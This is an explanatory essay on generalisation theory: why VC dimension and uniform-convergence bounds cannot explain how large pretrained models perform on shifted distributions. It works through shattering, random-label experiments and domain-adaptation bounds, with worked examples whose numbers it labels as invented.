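# Why large pretrained models may generalise out of distribution, and why VC dimension does not explain it

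## What do generalisation, distribution shift and VC dimension mean?

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on data that the model was not trained on. A large pretrained model is a neural network trained on a very large and varied dataset before being applied to a particular task, such as the models behind chatbots. These models often perform well on data quite unlike their training data, and there is no settled explanation of why. Most of the proposed explanations use terms from statistical learning theory, which was developed for a simpler situation than this one.

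### Training error, source error, target error

Picture a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Somebody takes 1,000 photographs with one phone, labels each of them by hand and fits a classifier to them: a function whose input is a photograph and whose output is "cat" or "dog". Some months later other people run the classifier on photographs from a different camera. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

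Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe the general setting with a space of inputs $X$, a space of labels $Y$ and an unknown probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ that generates the data. For the phone photographs, this is the source distribution. It depends on whatever affects which pictures appear, such as the lens, the owner's habits and whose pets live nearby. Photographs from the other camera follow the target distribution.

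A classifier $h$ then has three different errors. The notation comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), and recent work such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still uses it.

- Training error, $\hat\epsilon_S(h)$: the share of the 1,000 training photographs that $h$ gets wrong, say 1%.
- Source error, $\epsilon_S(h)$: the probability that $h$ is wrong on a fresh photograph from the phone, say 4%.
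- Target error, $\epsilon_T(h)$: the probability that $h$ is wrong on a photograph from the other camera, say 15%.

The generalisation gap is the source error minus the training error, which is 3 percentage points here. (Petersen and Zech use "generalization error" for the largest such gap over every function the method might have picked.) We can calculate only the training error directly. The other two are expectations over unknown distributions, so we can only estimate them, using labelled photographs that were not used for fitting.

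The gap between training error and source error arises because fitting selects a function for doing well on the training sample. If the function were fixed in advance, its error rate on a random sample would be an unbiased estimate of its source error, and the estimate would become more accurate as the sample grew. Suppose instead that fitting produces a lookup table that stores the 1,000 photographs with their labels and outputs "cat" for anything else. Its training error is zero, but if half of the phone's photographs show dogs, the table's source error is about 50%.

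Two people may label the same blurry photograph differently, in which case no function of the photograph can always be right. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this with a labelling function that can take fractional values, while *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* draws each label at random from a distribution that depends on the input. The lowest error any function could reach, which Petersen and Zech call the Bayes risk, is then above zero.

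### Fresh data and different data

People say that a classifier "generalises" both when it works on new photographs from the phone that took its training photographs and when it works on photographs from another camera. These are separate achievements, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

The textbook gives an example about coffee. Suppose someone builds a database of coffees and their quality to predict the quality of coffees they haven't tasted, but never buys coffee that costs less than one euro. A predictor fitted to this database cannot learn which cheap coffees are good. This does little harm while the same person uses it, because they will keep avoiding cheap coffee. But the same predictor may be useless to a student on a tight budget, even though its source error is unchanged.

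The definitions of classical learning theory assume the harmless case, where training and test data come from the same distribution. An explanatory post, *VC Theory Overview*, points this out for the standard framework, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. PAC learning asks for a method that finds a low-error function with high probability for any data distribution, but it doesn't let the distribution change between training and test. Whatever is rare in training is therefore rare in the test.

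Ben-David and colleagues use a spam filter as an example of the case where the distributions differ. Its developers train it on mail from a group of current users and then want it to work for a new user, who receives a different mix of mail. The filter may still work because users mostly agree on what spam is, but no amount of mail from the current users would establish that this agreement extends to the new user.

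The two problems separate neatly on paper:

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \big[\epsilon_S(h) - \hat\epsilon_S(h)\big] + \big[\epsilon_T(h) - \epsilon_S(h)\big]$$

With the figures above, this becomes 15 = 1 + 3 + 11. The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which shrinks for a suitable method as we train on more photographs from the phone. The second bracket is the change in error from switching cameras, which more phone photographs may or may not reduce. It can be negative if the other camera takes sharper pictures and the classifier makes fewer errors on them.

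### Ways in which a distribution can shift

A distribution over photographs $x$ and labels $y$ can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes while the other stays fixed.

A covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the labelling rule $p(y \mid x)$ does not ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). For example, switching to a camera with warmer colours changes how the pictures look but not which of them show a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

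The reverse is a concept shift, where the photographs stay the same but the right answers change. Suppose some photographs show a cat and a dog together, and the original labellers named the animal in front, but the new users name the larger one. Recognising cats and dogs more accurately would not help the classifier, because the old labels contain no information about the new rule.

The proportions of the classes can also change. If the new users run a cat shelter, 90% of the photographs may show cats instead of 50%, even though cats and dogs each look the same as before. This is a prior probability shift, or label shift, in which $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* calls the difference between this and covariate shift subtle, and blurry photographs show why. Suppose a cat and a dog are equally likely to produce a particular blurry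 picture. The picture shows a cat with probability 50% under the old proportions and 90% at the shelter. So the labelling rule $p(y \mid x)$ changes too, at least for ambiguous pictures, even though the definition of a cat is the same.

The proportions of subgroups within a label matter just as much. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of adult animals and 20% of puppies and kittens. If young animals make up 5% of the photographs, its overall error is 2.9%; if they make up half, it is 11%. The classifier and its error on each group are the same in both cases, and only the weights in the average differ. If age is visible in the picture and the labelling rule stays the same, this is formally a covariate shift, although it feels very different from a new lens.

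Finally, a model can meet kinds of input that were not in its training data. A classifier with only two outputs, neither of them "rabbit", will mislabel any picture of a rabbit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term "semantic shift" for the appearance of classes that were absent from training. A thermal image of a cat is new only in how it looks, because its correct label is one the model was trained on.

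Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, such as the rabbit, rather than for a change in the labelling rule. The safety-assurance paper defines label shift as a change in class proportions but illustrates it with an added class. "Out of distribution" also has a narrow sense and a broad one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the narrow sense, applying the term to single inputs that fall outside the familiar set. In the broad sense, test data are out of distribution whenever their distribution differs from the source distribution, even if every photograph could have come from the old phone. The broad sense is more useful for models trained on a large part of the public internet, because it is hard to name an input that such a source could never have produced. Actual shifts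 also tend to occur together, since people with another camera will usually have other pets.

### Hypothesis classes, shattering and VC dimension

A learning method's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can output. For a neural network with a fixed layout, each setting of the weights (the adjustable numbers) gives one function, and the class contains the functions for all possible settings.

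VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a hypothesis class is when there are two labels. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ inputs with "cat" or "dog". A hypothesis class shatters those inputs if, for every labelling, it contains a function that produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size. A class therefore has VC dimension $d$ if it shatters at least one set of $d$ inputs but no set of $d + 1$.

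Shattering matters because it makes a good fit uninformative. If a class shatters the 1,000 training photographs, it contains a function that fits the true labels with zero training error, and also one that fits labels assigned by coin toss equally well.

Intervals on a line are the easiest example to work through, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use them in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, as do Petersen and Zech. Suppose the classifier sees only the length of the snout in each photograph and outputs "dog" when that number lies in some interval $[a, b]$. The class is the set of all such intervals, including those with negative endpoints. If two photographs have snout lengths 1 and 2, the interval $[-1, 0]$ contains neither, $[0, 1]$ only the first, $[2, 3]$ only the second, and $[1, 2]$ both. These give all four possible labellings, so the class shatters the pair.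 With three photographs, any interval that contains the outer two lengths also contains the middle one. No interval gives the labelling dog, cat, dog, so the class cannot shatter any three points and its VC dimension is 2. If the classifier may use up to $s$ separate intervals, the VC dimension rises to $2s$.

If the classifier now uses two numbers, snout length and ear width, each photograph is a point in the plane. The class consists of all straight-line boundaries, with "dog" on one side and "cat" on the other. When three points form a triangle, a line that misses the triangle gives them all the same label, which accounts for two labellings because either side can be "dog". A line that cuts off one corner separates it from the other two, which gives six more labellings, two for each corner. These are all $2^3 = 8$ possible labellings, so the class shatters the three points. Three points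 in a row would fail, for the same reason as on the line, but a VC dimension of at least three requires only one arrangement that works.

For any four points, there is some labelling that no straight line can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, the line cannot label the three corners "dog" and the remaining point "cat", because any half-plane that contains the corners contains the whole triangle. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral with no dents, and the line cannot label one pair of opposite corners "dog" and the other pair "cat". The two diagonals cross, so a line separating the pairs would need to have the crossing point on both sides at once. The VC dimension of straight-line boundaries in the plane is therefore 3, and with $n$ numbers per photograph instead of two it is $n + 1$.

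In that last example the VC dimension equals the number of free parameters, but the two can differ. Petersen and Zech give an example with a single parameter $w$ and infinite VC dimension: the functions that output 1 when $\sin(wx) \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. The wave oscillates faster as $w$ grows, so there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which every labelling is fitted by some value of $w$.

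The definition of VC dimension involves only a class of functions and sets of inputs, not a probability distribution or a training procedure. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class has finite VC dimension if and only if it can be learned from a sample whose size does not depend on the distribution. Their result still assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

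### Pretraining as learning from a source distribution

The cat and dog photos had labels that somebody wrote by hand, but large models mostly learn without such labels. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes foundation models, another name for large pretrained models, as networks that first learn from massive and diverse datasets and that developers then adapt to many uses. The first stage is called pretraining, and for a language model it usually consists of predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The input $x$ is a stretch of text and the label $y$ is the token that comes next. Researchers call this method self-supervised because the text itself provides the label. Picking a random document from the collection and a random place to stop reading draws a pair $(x, y)$ from a source distribution, just as taking a photo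 with the phone does. The model outputs a probability for every possible token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next one. The source error is the expected loss on fresh text from the same distribution. It cannot reach zero, because text such as "she poured herself a cup of" has more than one sensible continuation. The target distribution is whatever people use the model for, such as exam questions or a company's private code, and success there may have a different measure, such as the share of correct answers.

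Large pretrained models often succeed on such targets, even though their hypothesis classes are very flexible and the classical guarantees cover only new data from the source. One proposal is that very low error on a very broad source carries over to other distributions. The definitions don't imply this, so the proposal still needs an explanation of why low error would carry over.

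## Why can VC dimension not explain success on a changed distribution?

VC dimension is central to statistical learning theory's explanation of why a model that fits its training data can do well on new data from the same distribution. The explanation does not extend to data from a different distribution, for three reasons that people often conflate. First, VC dimension does not depend on the data. Second, the theorems that use it assume that training and test data share one distribution. Third, for large networks the resulting guarantee is usually vacuous, meaning that it rules out no error rate, even when the distribution stays the same. Better mathematics might tighten the guarantee, and other measures of capacity do depend on the training data, but neither would account for the target distribution.

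### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose a hypothesis class has VC dimension $d$ and we draw $m$ labelled examples independently from the source distribution. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, give the VC bound with explicit constants. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\epsilon_S(h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(em/d)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

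The first square root accounts for flexibility, and it rises with $d$ and falls with $m$ (the $e$ is the constant 2.718). The second accounts for the chance, at most $\delta$, that the sample is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. This term grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks.

For the classifier that uses only snout length and outputs "dog" inside one interval, $d = 2$. With 1,000 photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, the first square root is 17 percentage points and the second is 4. So with 95% probability, the source error is at most 21 points above the training error. With 100,000 photographs, this bound falls below 3 points.

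The guarantee has to cover every function in the class at once because we don't know in advance which one training will pick. Theorists call this uniform convergence. There are infinitely many intervals, but on 1,000 photographs with different snout lengths, they produce only 500,501 of the $2^{1000}$ possible labellings. In general, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the number of labellings can double with each extra example until the sample size reaches the VC dimension, and beyond that it grows only polynomially. A bad classifier fits the sample only by luck, and a small number of labellings leaves few chances for this to happen.

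Blumer and colleagues proved a related theorem in 1989 for the case where some function in the class labels everything correctly. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate it as a condition on the sample size:

$$m \ge \frac{C\,d}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant and $\epsilon$ is the error we are willing to accept. If the sample is at least this large, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class that fits all $m$ examples has source error at most $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ slightly more than doubles the sample we need. In the VC bound, which doesn't require a perfect function to exist, halving the gap takes roughly four times as many examples.

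Neither formula contains a symbol for the target distribution.

### One number for every dataset

VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, so a network has the same VC dimension whether its training labels are correct or random.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, experimented with CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one, then trained standard image networks on the result without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, fitted all the random labels but was right on only 9.78% of the test images, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network again fitted everything, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. The generalisation gap was therefore about 14 points with true labels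 and 90 with random ones, although the VC dimension was the same.

This limits how tight any bound that depends only on the hypothesis class can be. Such a bound has to hold for both datasets, so it cannot guarantee a gap much below 90 points for either of them. (With two classes instead of ten, random labels would force a gap of about 50 points.) A better calculation of the VC dimension cannot remove this limit.

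The result also held for larger images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can give any outputs on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each (here $d$ is not the VC dimension). The construction places all the inputs along a line, puts a bend in the function between each neighbouring pair, and then solves for the slopes one at a time. For the cropped CIFAR10 images, this takes about 102,000 weights, and the networks in the experiment had more than a million. The experiments also show that ordinary training can find weights that fit random labels, which the theorem does not prove.

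Practitioners use regularisation, which might confine training to a smaller class than the full one, and the smaller class would then be the right one to measure. Two such techniques are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With both on, Inception still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, although a network called AlexNet failed to fit random labels under weight decay. Switching off weight decay and the random cropping of images lowered Inception's accuracy on the true CIFAR10 labels only from 89.05% to 85.75%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes more generally that even the class that training can reach under regularisation is not simple.

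Real photographs evidently have something that random labels lack, and training makes use of it. VC dimension leaves it out by definition.

### How large the bound is for large networks

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives bounds on the VC dimension of classical networks built from units such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network with $W$ weights in $L$ layers has a VC dimension at most of order $W L \log W$, and some networks come close to this bound.

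The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because a single weight can store many labels. Bartlett and colleagues write a list of labels as the binary digits of one number, such as 0.1011 for dog, cat, dog, dog. They set a weight to that number and use the later layers to read the digit that corresponds to the input. More layers can read more digits, which is why depth appears in the formula.

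Two invented but realistic language models show what this means in practice, ignoring the constants and taking logarithms to base 2.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights ($W$) | 1 billion | 8 billion |
| Layers ($L$) | 24 | 32 |
| Training tokens ($m$) | 20 billion | 15 trillion |
| $W L \log_2 W$ | 0.72 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Capacity divided by tokens | 36 | 0.56 |

The smaller model's estimated capacity is 36 times the size of the training set. A class with that capacity may shatter the training set, which would make a perfect fit uninformative.

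He and Tao's formula gives no useful bound for the larger model, even though the model has more training tokens than capacity. At its ratio of capacity to tokens, 0.56, the formula permits a gap of 133 percentage points, and no error rate can exceed 100%. The bound would fall below 100 points at about 45 trillion tokens. Lowering it to 10 points would take about 14 quadrillion tokens, some 950 times as many as the developers have.

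These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. With natural logarithms, the larger model's ratio becomes 0.39 and the permitted gap becomes 123 points, which is still vacuous. The lower bound from Bartlett and colleagues concerns specially constructed networks, so a particular architecture may have a smaller VC dimension. Their theorem covers feedforward classifiers with two possible outputs, whereas a language model has attention layers, which are not piecewise linear, and chooses among many thousands of tokens. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also lists the restriction to two-label problems as a limitation of the bound. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so 15 trillion of them carry less information than 15 trillion independent draws, which makes the bound looser.

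VC dimension also fails on unshifted data in ways other than giving loose bounds. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) proposed seven criteria for judging a bound and applied them to VC dimension.

| Criterion: the bound should... | VC dimension bound |
|---|---|
| Be higher for harder data | Fails: same value for every dataset |
| Fall with sample size as the real error does | Fails: one rate for all datasets, whereas real rates vary and are often slower |
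| Reflect differences between architectures | Fails: rises with the number of weights, while real error tends to fall or stay level |
| Reflect differences between training methods | Fails, unless the method changes the class itself |
| Be non-vacuous | Fails: VC dimension is typically much larger than the sample |
| Be easy to compute | Passes: good approximations exist |
| Be rigorous | Passes |

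Training sets have grown a great deal since 2020, and the larger model in the example shows that capacity no longer has to exceed the amount of training data. The other failures don't depend on training set size. None of the seven criteria concerns a second distribution.

### What happens when the distribution changes

Suppose the developers of the larger model did find 14 quadrillion independent tokens, and the bound guaranteed a gap of at most 10 points. That guarantee would cover only fresh text from the same source. If users then wrote in a dialect that was rare in the source, none of the quantities in the bound would change, so the bound would be the same whether the model did well or badly.

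*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this kind that needs no imaginary data. It considers networks with few parameters relative to the data, where the VC bound is informative, and training data that form tight, well-separated clusters. Such a network can be constructed by hand with zero training error, and the bound then forces its test error towards zero as the sample grows. But away from the clusters, it is easy to find test inputs that the network gets wrong. This does not contradict the bound, which holds only for test data with the same distribution as the training data, and such data would lie in the clusters too.

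Aaronson and colleagues give an even simpler example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs and does extremely well on its source distribution. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Then someone gives the network photographs in which that pixel is yellow.

Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red corner and 1 for a yellow one. The network may have learned either $x$ or $x \oplus y$, where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

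| Photograph | Corner | Output of $x$ | Output of $x \oplus y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

The two rules always agree on photographs with red corners, so they have the same training and source error, and even a million more source photographs would not distinguish them. They also belong to the same hypothesis class, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other. But they always disagree on photographs with yellow corners. If real networks that approximate these rules each misclassify 2% of source photographs, and only the corner pixel changes, then the first will misclassify 2% of target photographs and the second 98%.

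Any formula that uses only the hypothesis class, the sample and the source error must therefore give the same value for both networks, and for one of them that value will be badly wrong or useless. Tightening the bound cannot fix this, because a guarantee on the target that covers every function in the class has to allow for the 98%.

Aaronson and colleagues point out that nobody seriously expects an actual network to fail in this way. The outcome depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning which hypothesis it favours when several fit equally well, and VC dimension does not measure that. They propose a preference for hypotheses that use few features. They also extend the theorem of Blumer and colleagues to changed distributions, but to do so they add a separate number that compares the source distribution with the target.

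### Measures that take account of the data

Learning theorists have long known that VC dimension ignores the data, and they have developed relatives of it that do not.

VC entropy is a measure of capacity that depends on the distribution of inputs. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the logarithm of the average number of different labellings that a function class can produce on a sample from the source distribution. It can replace VC dimension in the bound. In principle this could make the bound much tighter, because VC dimension depends on the worst possible arrangement of inputs, and real inputs may be less awkward.

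Taking the source distribution into account barely helps in one case where we can do the calculation. A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that straight-line boundaries in the plane can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings of any four points, provided that no three lie on a line. The count is the same wherever the points are, so the source distribution hardly matters. Pastore and colleagues report the same for kernel machines, which draw a flat boundary after transforming the inputs. The VC entropy of these machines grows in proportion to VC dimension and to the logarithm of the sample size, as the classical bound does. But when they require several versions of one object to share a label, as one would expect of photographs of the same cat, the entropy can fall as the sample grows.

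Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin tosses on the inputs actually in the sample. With outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, its empirical version is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_m(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a coin toss worth $+1$ or $-1$. For each set of tosses we find the function in the class that agrees with them best, and then we average over all possible tosses. A class with a single function scores 0, and a class that can fit any labelling of the sample scores 1. Zhang and colleagues saw that their experiment is close to a direct measurement of this quantity. Since their networks fitted random labels perfectly, they expected a value near 1, which gives no useful bound.

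The formula contains the inputs $x_i$ but not their labels. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that the measure therefore has the same value for an easy labelling rule as for a hard one on the same photographs, and they mark it as failing the same five criteria as VC dimension.

Both measures have a more basic limitation when the distribution changes, because we calculate them only from source data. In the red-pixel example, where all the source data have red corners, their values are the same whatever colour the corners are in the target.

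The remaining hope for this approach, at least on the source distribution, was to shrink the hypothesis class from every function a network can represent to only those that training produces on the data in question. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that even this can fail.

Their first example is a linear classifier whose inputs consist of a few numbers that indicate the class and a very large number that are pure noise. One pass of training produces weights for both parts. On a training example, the informative part adds 4 to the score of the correct class and the noise adds about 32, because the weights were fitted to that example's noise. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights and adds almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the answer is right. Reversing the sign of all the noise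 in the training set changes its contribution to about $-32$, so the total is about $-28$ and the classifier gets every example wrong.

The reversed dataset is as likely to be drawn as the original, because reversing the sign of the noise doesn't change its distribution. Uniform convergence requires that, for nearly all samples, every classifier in the class has an error on the sample close to its source error. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that at least one of these samples has a reversed version that is also among them. For a classifier whose source error is at most $\epsilon$, the best possible bound of this type is therefore at least $1 - \epsilon$.

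They found the same effect in a neural network trained in the ordinary way. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had a hidden layer of 100,000 units. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, even though they had the same distribution as an ordinary sample.

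More recent bounds that use the size of the weights instead of their number have a related problem. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on increasing amounts of data from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the number of training examples $m$ grew, test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, while two published bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With ten times the data, the error would fall to a little over a third of its value, and the bounds would become at least 4.8 times as large. These results are for a batch size of 1, and the bounds were better with larger batches.

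The negative result has limits, most of which Nagarajan and Kolter state. It concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training error and source error in both directions, and it doesn't rule out success for networks trained with explicit regularisation. Valle-Pérez and Louis list several ways round it, such as one-sided bounds or bounds that depend directly on the training sample. They conclude that a satisfactory bound must account for which functions training tends to produce. Compression bounds and their own bound are attempts to do this.

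Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small irregularities where data are rare. If so, a model with low error on the source distribution could have higher error on a target distribution that puts more weight on those regions, because mistakes that are rare on the source would become more common.

### What VC theory does establish

None of this refutes the VC bound, which covers the worst case over all distributions. Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst case is real by training networks on random labels. The same network that works on photographs can fit a randomly labelled training set perfectly and learn nothing that generalises. Petersen and Zech show that when the sample is smaller than the VC dimension, generalisation is impossible for at least some distributions, but these need not include the distributions of ordinary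 photographs and text.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also points out that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable under every distribution, but that this doesn't mean it can explain why one training method succeeds on one distribution. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that the classical VC bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor, among bounds that depend only on the hypothesis class, so its weakness is not due to a poor proof.

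VC theory was also not developed to explain generalisation under distribution shift. Its standard bounds assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it is a mistake to use them to explain success on a different one.

The proposal that low source error carries over to other distributions hardly needs VC dimension, because developers can measure the finished model's error on held-out source data. The model is then a single fixed function, so the flexibility term drops out of the bound, leaving only the allowance for bad luck. With 10,000 independent examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the source error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, for a network of any size. This leaves unexplained the difference between target error and source error, which depends on that function and the two distributions.

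## How could low source error limit error on a new distribution?

The argument from scale starts from the low source error of large pretrained models. Different researchers hold different parts of the argument, and nobody seems to have set out the whole. Written as premises, it runs:

1. Training a larger model on more data lowers its source error.
2. A very broad source distribution overlaps with many of the distributions on which people later use the model.
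3. Where source and target overlap and share a labelling rule, low source error limits target error.

If all of this is true, a large enough model trained on broad enough data will have low error on many targets that nobody had in mind during training.

Only the step from source error to target error is a theorem. The claim that scale lowers source error rests on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the losses of trained models. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that such a law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. The claim about overlap is also empirical, and theorists tend to assume it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that the pretraining distribution covers the tasks of interest, because they see little hope that next-token prediction would otherwise produce a useful model for those tasks. Whether a particular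 target shares the source's labelling rule is also an empirical question.

There are two standard ways to make "overlap" and "limits" precise. One adds a penalty to the source error, and the other divides the source error by a number below 1. The choice between them matters a great deal for an argument about scale.

### Adding a penalty for the shift

If the phone and the other camera share a labelling rule, a classifier's target error can exceed its source error only because the photographs it gets wrong are more common on the other camera. The increase therefore cannot exceed the largest change in the probability of any event between the two cameras. This is the total variation distance, and Feng and Tian (2024) derive a bound from it in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides.

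This distance takes every event into account, including those irrelevant to classification. If the new camera leaves a faint pattern of sensor noise in every picture, the probability of the event "this picture contains the pattern" goes from 0 to 1. The distance is then at its maximum and the bound is vacuous, even if the noise has no effect on any classifier we might use. Ben-David and colleagues add that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their remedy is to count only the events relevant to the hypothesis class, which are the regions where two of its functions disagree.

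Write $\epsilon_S(h, h')$ for the probability that classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different outputs on a source photograph, and $\epsilon_T(h, h')$ for the same probability on the target. The HΔH-divergence ("H delta H", where delta stands for the disagreement between two functions in the class $\mathcal{H}$) is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\epsilon_S(h, h') - \epsilon_T(h, h')\big|$$

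It lies between 0 and 2. (Feng and Tian leave out the factor of 2, so the "half" in the result below does not appear in their version.)

The bound also depends on the joint error, $\lambda = \epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the function in the class with the smallest sum of source and target error. If $\lambda$ is large, no function in the class does well on both cameras, so training on the phone's photographs cannot produce one.

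The derivation uses the triangle inequality for errors. If $h$ gets a photograph wrong, then either $h^*$ gets it wrong too or the two disagree about it, so the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the probability that they disagree. Likewise, if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the probability that they disagree is at most the sum of their errors. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
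\epsilon_T(h) &\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h, h^*) \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h, h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \\
&= \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use the triangle inequality, and the second uses the definition of the divergence.

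Here it is with invented numbers. Our classifier $h$ is wrong on 2% of the phone's photographs. The benchmark $h^*$ is wrong on 1% of the phone's photographs and 2% of the new camera's, so $\lambda = 0.03$. On the phone, the two classifiers disagree on at most 2% + 1% = 3% of photographs. Suppose the divergence is 0.20. Then no pair of classifiers in the class can disagree more than 10 points more often on the new camera, so these two disagree on at most 13% of its photographs. Since $h^*$ is wrong on another 2%, $h$ is wrong on at most 15%:

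$$0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15$$

This weakens the argument that scale helps by lowering source error, because source error contributes only 2 of the bound's 15 percentage points here. Cutting source error to a tenth would lower the bound to 13.2%, and eliminating it would lower the bound to 13%.

### Why the bound fails for large networks

VC dimension doesn't appear anywhere in the derivation. It comes in when we have to estimate the terms from samples. With $m'$ unlabelled photographs from each camera and a class of VC dimension $d$, Ben-David and colleagues replace the true divergence with the measured one and add an allowance for sampling error:

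$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

For the classifiers that use an interval of snout lengths ($d = 2$), with 100,000 photographs from each camera and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 9 percentage points. For the larger invented language model, with 15 trillion tokens from each distribution, it comes to about 2,360 points. If we estimate the source error from the training sample instead of held-out data, we also have to add the allowance from the ordinary VC bound.

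Even if we knew the divergence and $\lambda$ exactly, the bound would be useless for a large network, because the two terms trade off as the class gets richer. Adding functions can only lower $\lambda$, which is a minimum over the class, and can only raise the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of functions in the class.

At one extreme, a class whose only member is "always answer cat" has a divergence of zero, since a function never disagrees with itself, but its $\lambda$ is the share of dogs on one camera plus the share on the other. At the other extreme is a class that contains every function. Its $\lambda$ is as low as it can be, and its divergence has risen to the distance over all events that the HΔH-divergence was meant to improve on. (*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the HΔH-divergence never exceeds that distance, whatever the class.)

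Large networks are close to the rich extreme. Suppose the class contains the function "always answer cat" and also a function that answers "cat" for every phone photograph and "dog" for every photograph with the new camera's noise pattern. These two functions never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target. The divergence is 2, half of it is 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%. The maximum covers every pair in the class, so the camera detector counts even though no reasonable training run would produce it. Aaronson and colleagues make the same criticism with their red-pixel example, in which the penalty can be maximal even when transfer is intuitively easy.

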